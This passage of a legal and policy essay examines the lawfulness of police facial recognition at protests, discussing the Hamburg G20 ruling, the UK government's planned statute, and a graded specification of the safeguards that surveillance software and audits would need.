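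- Section 48 expressly allows police to process biometric data, and he could not set it aside as too vague without first applying it to the facts.
- He could have imposed conditions instead, such as written rules for searches and an automatic log of each use.

The court also thought the database was strictly necessary, because officers would have needed years to go through the recordings by eye. It doubted that a regulator may ever refuse to apply an Act of parliament as too vague, but did not decide this. The judgment is weaker support for general powers than the result suggests, because the court found that Caspar had gone about his task in the wrong way but left open whether section 48 would satisfy a constitutional court.

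The court's emphasis on actual use is reasonable for a regulator issuing an order in an individual case. It is a poor guide to the "prescribed by law" test because *Bridges* showed that the test depends on what the rules permit, not on current practice.

The limits on the Hamburg searches were informal. A prosecutor told the judges that he had instructed police to search only for suspects in cases of medium or serious crime, but he had never put this in writing. The judges also asked to see a formal order setting up the database, but police had none. Nobody outside the investigation could have read these limits, and the prosecutor could have changed them orally.

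The court also gave protesters less protection than Article 11 does, since Article 11 still protects peaceful marchers when others nearby turn violent. It thought people were in the database because they had been close to serious crimes, often by choice, and was not convinced that the searches would deter anyone from protesting as a permanent live system might. Yet someone who knows that police may keep a facial template of everyone near a riot has an obvious reason to avoid the next large march.

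Caspar sought permission to appeal. Police deleted the database in 2020, saying they no longer needed it. Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20* reports that the commissioner had serious concerns about how police had logged their access to it. Logging was one of the conditions the court had suggested he impose.

### The British government's plan for a statute

Britain may soon replace its mixture of common law and police policy with a statute. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, consulted the public from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. According to Liberty's *Facial recognition*, it asked, among other things, how police could use facial recognition in a "balanced way" at protests. Liberty answered that police should never use it at protests.

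The consultation received 1,261 responses online and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Home Office did not treat the responses as representative of public opinion, and separately surveyed 3,920 adults in England and Wales. It published its conclusions in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* on 4 November 2026. The government plans a statute that gives police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations. It also plans an independent body to monitor and enforce compliance.

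The Home Office's accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that the technology will need independent testing for bias. The new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using facial recognition. The government will also write a statutory code of practice. The use of facial recognition must be "intelligence led and proportionate", which the Home Office explains as using it only when officers believe "wanted people could be present in an area".

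That condition appears to answer the main complaint in *Thompson and Carlo*, that people on a watchlist need not have any connection with the place where police use it. In practice it might exclude very little, because an officer could honestly believe that wanted people might be present at any large march in London. In the Metropolitan Police's 2026 log, about one scanned face in 1,600 triggered an alert, and nearly all the alerts seem to have been correct. At that rate, a march of 20,000 people would include about 12 on the watchlist. The lower rate at King's Cross on the day of the May protests would still give about five.

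The meaning of "wanted" is also unclear. The same announcement praises police for using the cameras at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, seven of whom they arrested. The other 79 were apparently not wanted for anything, and police were checking whether they obeyed their restrictions. A law that limited the technology to wanted people would have prevented most of those stops.

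The announcement does not mention protests. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, says in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that live facial recognition conflicts directly with rights including peaceful assembly, and that the government acknowledges in its response that the technology could interfere with them. He supports the plan but wants to know how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards will be in the Act rather than the code. On 17 November 2026, he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

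### Statute or police policy

A statute can restrict police more tightly than a policy, but it can also leave most of the limits to officials. The AI Act, the Hamburg searches and London's rules for public events differ considerably:

| Rules | Whom police may look for | Where | Which offences | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, live recognition | Victims, missing people, suspects and people behind a serious threat | Within the area set by the authorisation | For suspects, 16 types of serious crime | A judge or independent authority |
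| Hamburg's G20 searches | Suspects in particular investigations | In recordings connected with the summit | Medium and serious crime, under an oral instruction | A prosecutor |
| London policy, public events | Suspects, people wanted by the courts and some convicted offenders, among others | At or near the event, or at the closest transport access points | Different offences for each group | A senior police officer |

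The best argument for a statute is that it can require judges to approve deployments and give a regulator the power to take a force to court. A police policy can do neither, however strictly the force promises to supervise itself. A force also could not loosen an Act when it wanted to look for more people. A statute would bind every force, whereas Webster has seen practice differ between the forces he observed.

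Civil liberties groups argue that Parliament should have decided on the technology before police began to use it widely. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) points out that the technology has spread across police forces without any specific legislation. Liberty's response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, recommends a model inspired by the AI Act. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights organisations sent the Home Office a list of minimum protections in June 2026.

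Policies are easier to change than statutes when the technology or the evidence changes. The Home Office's *Options assessment* acknowledges the risk of "technology outgrowing law". The Metropolitan Police published a new policy less than four months after Thompson and Carlo brought their claim. More than eleven months after beginning its consultation, the government had still not introduced a bill. If a test showed that a threshold produced racially biased errors, waiting for Parliament to amend an Act could expose many more people to those errors.

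Protesters may also find a policy easier to defeat in court than a statute. Under the Human Rights Act, judges can quash a police policy that breaches Convention rights, but they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with those rights. An incompatible Act stays in force unless the government or Parliament changes it. This difference would matter if a majority in Parliament wanted to use facial recognition against its opponents. Hungary's parliament took one day to give police a much wider power than the one in London's policy.

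The arguments for flexibility apply better to some rules than others. Software settings may need to change every year, but there is little technical reason to keep changing which crimes justify scanning a march or who must approve it. A force also has more to gain from widening those rules than from adjusting a threshold. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends putting general rules, oversight and key safeguards in an Act, and detailed rules in secondary legislation. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform organisation, suggests defining the technology by its purpose and function, so that new products do not make the law outdated.

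Dividing the rules between an Act and a code of practice only works if the Act contains the important limits. If the Act merely required facial recognition to be "intelligence led and proportionate", the code would have to specify whom police may look for at a protest and for which offences. Much would then depend on the code's legal force. Police must already "have regard" to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, but they may depart from it if they have good reasons. The Home Office promises that the new code will contain rules "all forces must abide by", which would be a stronger obligation if Parliament writes it into the Act.

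## What the test would require of an AI system

Someone has to turn the limits on live facial recognition into software settings, forms and logs, whether those limits are set out in an Act, a code of practice or a police policy. Courts have supplied only some of the limits.

Official bodies have been more specific. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021), written by the consultative committee of its data protection treaty, Convention 108, recommend that legislators set rules for each type of use. These rules should cover the algorithm's minimum accuracy, how to audit it and how to trace what it did. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft Guidelines 05/2022 on police use of facial recognition in May 2022. The EDPB (2023) adopted the final version a year later, and it resembled the draft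 with a few exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*. Neither set of guidelines binds British police.

### A specification graded by authority

In the table, "required" means a court has treated the item as necessary for the rules to be lawful. "Named as missing" means a court criticised its absence but decided the case on another ground. "Recommended" means an official body asks for it, and "not required" means a court considered it and did not insist on it. The last column contains suggestions for engineers, which no court has ordered.

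| Subject | What the rules should cover | Authority | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Situations and aims that allow a search | Named as missing in *Glukhin* | Refuse a search outside the approved purpose |
| Watchlist | Clear criteria for who can be on it | Required in *Bridges* | Reject entries without a valid reason, and remove them when the reason ends |
| Image sources | Where the pictures may come from | Not required in *Bridges*; recommended by the Council of Europe | Record each picture's source, date and quality |
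| Place | Criteria for choosing locations | Required in *Bridges* | Work only in the approved area |
| Link between watchlist and place | Reason to expect the listed people there | Not required in *Bridges* | Record any known link |
| Time | Reasons for the timing of a deployment | Recommended by the Council of Europe | Stop at the approved time |
| Unmatched faces | Immediate, automatic deletion | Required in *Bridges* | Delete the template and keep proof |
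| Stored data | Limits on keeping, using and sharing it | Required in Strasbourg case law | Enforce the limits and log access |
| Approval | Procedure for authorising use | Named as missing in *Glukhin* | Stop applicants from approving their own requests |
| Records | An official record that the person can obtain | Named as missing in *Glukhin* | Log every search and alert |
| Supervision and remedies | Checks on police and a way to complain | Named as missing in *Glukhin* | Give inspectors the original logs |
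| Threshold | A fixed setting | Not required by the High Court in *Bridges* | Lock it and log every change |
| Accuracy | A minimum standard | Recommended by the Council of Europe | Record the software version and publish error rates with test conditions |
| Auditing and tracing | How to check what the system did | Recommended by the Council of Europe | Keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed |

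Some of these grades have weaker support than they suggest. In *Glukhin*, the Strasbourg judges mentioned the lack of a record when explaining why they accepted the applicant's account of the search, but did not include it in their list of gaps in Russian law. The High Court's remark about settings comes from a judgment that the Court of Appeal reversed on legality.

Software controls do not satisfy the test by themselves. South Wales Police's system already deleted unmatched faces, but the Court of Appeal still wanted the rules to require deletion. A written rule without a software control works only if each officer remembers and obeys it. Police therefore need both a written rule and a software control for each item in the table.

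### Purposes, watchlists and images

London already has many of the written rules. An officer requesting a deployment fills in a form that follows the policy's conditions, and the authorising officer completes a second part on people's rights and proportionality. Holgate and Farbey examined a blank copy of the form, but they do not describe any link between it and the software that would keep the cameras off if the form were missing or the watchlist did not match it.

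To create such a link, each approval could produce a file listing the purpose, area, times and permitted categories of people, and the system would load only a watchlist that fits those terms. At the imagined Oxford Street march, if police had approval only to find a man wanted for a stabbing, the system would accept his pictures and reject the usual list of more than 17,000 people. If they had approval for a crime hotspot, the system would reject anyone listed only for a public order offence.

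Software can check that an officer has given a reason but not that the reason is true. An officer who invented intelligence about the stabbing suspect would still get a valid ticket. The control would prevent mistakes and stop police from gradually widening their searches, but someone would still have to examine the intelligence.

Watchlist entries also need an expiry date. The Metropolitan Police deletes each list within 24 hours, but the next list can still contain outdated entries. If 1% of the entries on a list of 17,800 were outdated because a court had withdrawn a warrant or police no longer suspected someone, officers could stop any of 178 people for no valid reason. If the cameras recognised one of them, police would probably record a true alert, because the software had matched the right face. Published error rates would not reveal the problem. The system should therefore link each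 entry to the warrant, order or investigation behind it, and check that this basis is still valid just before the deployment.

Edward Bridges asked for rules on where watchlist images come from, but neither court thought them necessary. London's policy nevertheless has an annex on watchlist images. An image's source matters more at protests, because police might take someone's picture from a social media post about an earlier march. The Council of Europe's guidelines state that police need a specific legal basis to make a biometric template from such a picture, and cannot rely only on the person having made it public. The EDPB's draft similarly states that someone who posts a photograph has not also published the template that software can extract from it.

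### Deletion, approval and records

Automatic deletion protects most marchers, but nobody outside the police force can see it happen. The system can count the face templates it creates, matches and deletes without keeping copies of them, and an inspector can check that the numbers add up. The inspector could also walk past the cameras and then check whether the system has stored their face.

Deleting a template does not protect a marcher's anonymity if police can make a new one from the video. London's police may keep footage for up to 31 days, and Holgate and Farbey do not explain whether the blurring of unmatched faces is permanent in the stored recording. In *Glukhin*, the Strasbourg court noted its earlier ruling in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020) that storing police photographs interferes with private life if police could apply facial recognition to them. The system should blur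 the recording permanently, or block its release for a face search without separate approval.

English courts have not required approval from outside the police. In a 2020 report quoted in *Glukhin*, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights suggested that states consider having an independent body, preferably a judicial one, authorise facial recognition at assemblies. Software can enforce either police or independent approval by not starting until the right person has approved the request. Stopping a deployment needs fewer conditions, because it can only reduce the scanning and so is unlikely to harm marchers. London's policy gives the commander on the ground "absolute discretion" to suspend or end a deployment.

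Records are harder to design for live recognition than for a search of stored images, because a record of every person scanned would defeat the purpose of deleting their data. Police could instead keep a public record of each deployment, with the place, times, purpose, match threshold, software version and categories of people on the watchlist. A marcher who was there could use this record to challenge the deployment, and police would not have to keep any data about that marcher.

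People who trigger an alert need their own record of it. Under the search power in *Roberts*, officers had to tell the person which power they were using, what they were looking for and why. After an alert, an officer could similarly give the person a reference number for a record containing the similarity score, the threshold, the reason for the stop and its outcome. Police could withhold the watchlist picture if it showed someone else.

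Correcting a false match can require more data about the person misidentified. The Council of Europe's guidelines give people the right to request a correction so that the error does not happen again. To avoid mistaking Shaun Thompson for his brother again, the system would have to store a template of Thompson's face. A warning on his brother's entry that he has a close relative who looks like him would be less intrusive, and might be enough if officers read it before approaching anyone.

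### Accuracy and software updates

The Council of Europe's guidelines recommend keeping dated records of an algorithm's reliability so that changes are visible. They list lighting, the angle of the face and face coverings among the factors that affect reliability. An error rate without these details is of little use to a marcher. A force should publish each error rate with the software version, threshold, watchlist length, lighting, crowd density and share of people wearing masks. It should also say which conditions it has not tested.

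The Metropolitan Police recorded fewer false alerts after it raised its threshold in July 2024. From January to 10 September that year, 2.1% of alerts were false, according to figures in Holgate and Farbey's judgment. At that rate, nine or ten of the 453 alerts in the rest of 2024 would have been false, but none was. The higher threshold is a likely explanation, although a change in the watchlists or crowds could have contributed.

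A software update is harder to notice than a new threshold. Each version may turn faces into numbers differently, so the same two photographs might score 0.63 in one version and 0.66 in the next. With a threshold of 0.64, only the second version would alert an officer, even though the watchlist, the threshold and every written rule were the same.

A software update can raise the risk of false alerts for one group without changing the overall error rate. Suppose the old version produces ten false alerts per million faces, three of them on Black people, and the new version also produces ten, but eight on Black people. The risk for Black passers-by has more than doubled, but a force that publishes only the overall rate would report no change.

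Police should therefore treat each update as a new system until someone has tested it:

1. The supplier tells the force what it has changed and does not install anything remotely without approval.
2. An independent tester runs the same footage and watchlist through the old and new versions, and compares the errors for different groups.
3. A named senior officer chooses the threshold for the new version and records the reasons.
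4. The force publishes the results and keeps the old version in case it has to switch back.

The tester should keep some of the footage secret from suppliers, who could otherwise adjust their software to perform well on familiar faces. The tester also needs to replace the footage from time to time, because a test using footage from one sunny week is weak evidence of how the software will perform at a march on a winter evening.

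The official guidelines support much of this procedure. The Council of Europe wants suppliers to assess the effect on data protection when they modify a product, and public bodies to assess minimum accuracy before buying one. The EDPB asks police to evaluate the algorithm regularly and systematically. In Britain, the equality duty that South Wales Police breached is a firmer legal basis for the procedure, because a force that tested one version and uses another can hardly show that it has looked for bias.

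The "prescribed by law" test is a weaker basis for challenging an update that changes only accuracy, because the update gives officers no new freedom to choose targets. The test is more relevant if an update adds a function, such as following a person from one camera to the next, because police would then have a new power that their published rules might not mention. The EDPB warns in its draft that facial recognition is software, so police can add it to existing cameras, where it is easily hidden. New functions should stay switched off until the rules cover them.

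### Independent audit where police cannot publish

Under the Council of Europe's guidelines, police may limit transparency about their databases if openness would harm an investigation, but supervisory authorities should see impact assessments, audits and reports. An auditor with access to the secret material could check it and publish the results without the names.

The watchlist at King's Cross on the day of the May 2026 protests contained 17,314 people. An auditor could choose 200 entries at random and check whether each person belonged to a permitted category. If all 200 did, the auditor could be about 95% confident that no more than 1.5% of the list, or roughly 260 people, fell outside those categories. The public would learn far more from that result than from a promise that the list was "intelligence-led", and publishing it would not alert any suspects.

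The auditor could also examine the intelligence that police relied on when they decided to scan one march and not another. Comparing several such decisions might show whether police applied the same standard to groups with different politics. Random samples would be less useful because police make few decisions about protests, so the auditor could read them all.

Audit can replace publication only if the auditor is independent and can act on the results. According to the Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection*, a guide to human rights law on AI, the European Court of Human Rights prefers judges to supervise secret surveillance but accepts other bodies that are independent of the police and have enough power to exercise "effective and continuous control". The Council of Europe also notes that in *Zoltán Varga v. Slovakia* (2021) the court objected to supervision that merely endorsed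 the security services' actions without checking the facts. An auditor of facial recognition would similarly need the original logs, not a selection prepared by the police, and a way to stop unlawful use.

London's arrangements fall short of this. The police force's Technology Board oversees live facial recognition and answers to the force's Management Board. Internal oversight can find careless work, but police cannot expect the public to accept secrecy in return for it.

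An audit cannot replace published rules. An auditor can tell the public that everyone on a watchlist met the criteria, but people need to know the criteria to judge whether they might be on it. If the criteria are vague, the auditor has to decide what they mean, and marchers then depend on the auditor's judgment as well as the officer's. For instance, to decide whether blocking a road threatens public safety, an auditor would have to make the rule more precise.

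An audit also cannot give a wrongly stopped person a remedy. The march will usually be over before the auditor reports, which is too late for anyone who stayed at home for fear of the cameras. Good reports over several years might make people less afraid, but only if they trusted the auditor.

### Self-learning software and explanations

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered software that changes its own criteria in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. The case concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to give passenger records to national authorities, which compare them with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In December 2022, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued a statement on what the ruling meant for the use of passenger data across the EU.

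The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that "pre-determined" ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It was also concerned that if nobody can work out why a program picked out a passenger, that passenger may be unable to challenge the decision effectively in court.

This does not bar police from using machine learning. A manufacturer can train software on millions of faces and then sell a fixed version, which does not keep learning in use and gives the same score each time it compares the same two templates. A system that adjusted itself after every alert, using officers' decisions as new training data, would be much closer to what the court ruled out. An update that someone has tested and approved would not be self-learning in this sense.

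The Convention test probably does not impose a general ban on self-learning software. The EU court relied on the wording of one directive and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whereas Article 11(2) does not mention pre-determined criteria. A facial recognition system that retrained itself would still search for the people the published rules allowed, even if it made different mistakes each week. Those mistakes would be a serious accuracy problem, but they would affect legality only indirectly.

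The Convention test should go as far as the EU ruling when the criteria for suspicion come from the software. If a system learned to flag marchers for a pattern of behaviour that no person had chosen, people could not learn from any published rule what might attract police attention. Marchers would be no better protected than if an officer were acting on a whim. Rules that do not specify "against whom" officials may use a power are defective, whether an officer or a program makes that choice.

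The same distinction suggests that police mostly do not need explainable algorithms for face matching. An officer, the person stopped or a judge can check whether two pictures show the same person without knowing how the software calculated the score. Clear limits on officers, a reliable record and a tested error rate protect the person better than a description of the software's internal calculations. An alert for suspicious behaviour is different because there may be no fact to check it against. The person then needs to know which behaviour led to the alert, and police can explain that only if the software's output identifies it.

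The EDPB warns in its draft that human review of matches may not be a sufficient safeguard and that reviewers need to question the software's results. Figures in Holgate and Farbey's judgment support the warning. Of the 12 false alerts in London between 1 January and 10 October 2025, only four led to no contact with the person, so the officers' check prevented at most a third of the possible mistaken encounters. Police should record how often officers reject an alert and why, because a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software adds little protection.

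Relying too heavily on alerts also carries a legal risk. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines, if officers act solely on the results of live facial recognition, the decision can count as fully automated even though a person carried it out. Anyone significantly affected by the decision can then insist that police consider their views. Showing the officer both pictures before the score might encourage a more independent judgment, but a force should test whether it does.

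### Retrospective searches and crowd analysis

Most of the specification also suits retrospective searches, but the limits on place and time have to change. The location of the camera matters less than which recordings police may search, how old those recordings may be and which database police may compare them with. The system should refuse searches of protest footage when the offence under investigation is not on a published list, and should log every search, whether or not it succeeds.

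A time limit on searches would be particularly valuable to protesters. OVD-Info's report on Russia, quoted in *Glukhin*, describes cases in which police acted more than six months after a protest, leaving people who had taken part unsure for months whether police would act against them. A British rule might let police search for someone suspected of serious violence for as long as they can lawfully keep the recording, but only for a few weeks if the offence is minor. Police would also have to tell people about a search once this could no longer harm the investigation. Without that requirement, someone like the man in Vienna would learn of the search only if he asked.

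The EDPB rejects the idea that searching after the event is inherently safer. In a scenario attached to the final guidelines, it considered facial recognition for a riot investigation disproportionate, Biometric Update reports. That scenario resembles the Hamburg database, which a German court allowed. Their disagreement is partly about necessity, so even a search system that met every item in the specification might be unlawful.

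Some video software analyses crowds without identifying anyone, for example by counting people, following their movement or detecting human outlines. The EDPB's draft suggests that such software may not process biometric data in the legal sense if it does not aim to identify individuals. A protester would then find it harder to rely on *Bridges*, where the interference with privacy came from extracting unique data from each face. They could still argue under Article 11 that the analysis discourages people from marching, but would need evidence of that.

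English courts have not ruled on the use of such tools at protests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons For AI Use By Public Authorities In Divisional Court's Decision* (2026) argues that the London judgment also matters for other kinds of AI. The law firm thinks the judgment suggests that public authorities may have broad discretion if they have a proper framework and take proportionality seriously, but leaves open how general that framework can be.

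Because crowd analysis has no watchlist, its rules have to specify which events the software may report. A rule such as "more than five people per square metre" is easy to understand and can be tested. "Unusual movement" could describe a dance, a sit-down protest or people running from the rain. If police send officers towards whatever the software flags as unusual, the term gives marchers hardly more guidance than the "hunch" that the Strasbourg court criticised in *Gillan and Quinton*.

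Software said to detect anger in a crowd would be even harder to justify. The Council of Europe's guidelines describe emotion recognition as only "arguably" able to reveal inner feelings, and recommend a ban on linking it to decisions such as hiring. At a demonstration, people may be angry about what they are protesting against, and the software would have to distinguish that anger from an intention to hurt someone.

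Police could also combine crowd analysis with facial recognition. Detecting a dense crowd does not require identifying anyone in it, but the same camera could send images of faces to a facial recognition program. The rules should therefore treat any such connection as a facial recognition search, with its own purpose, approval and record. Otherwise a force could install cameras for crowd safety and later use them to identify marchers, without any change visible to the public.
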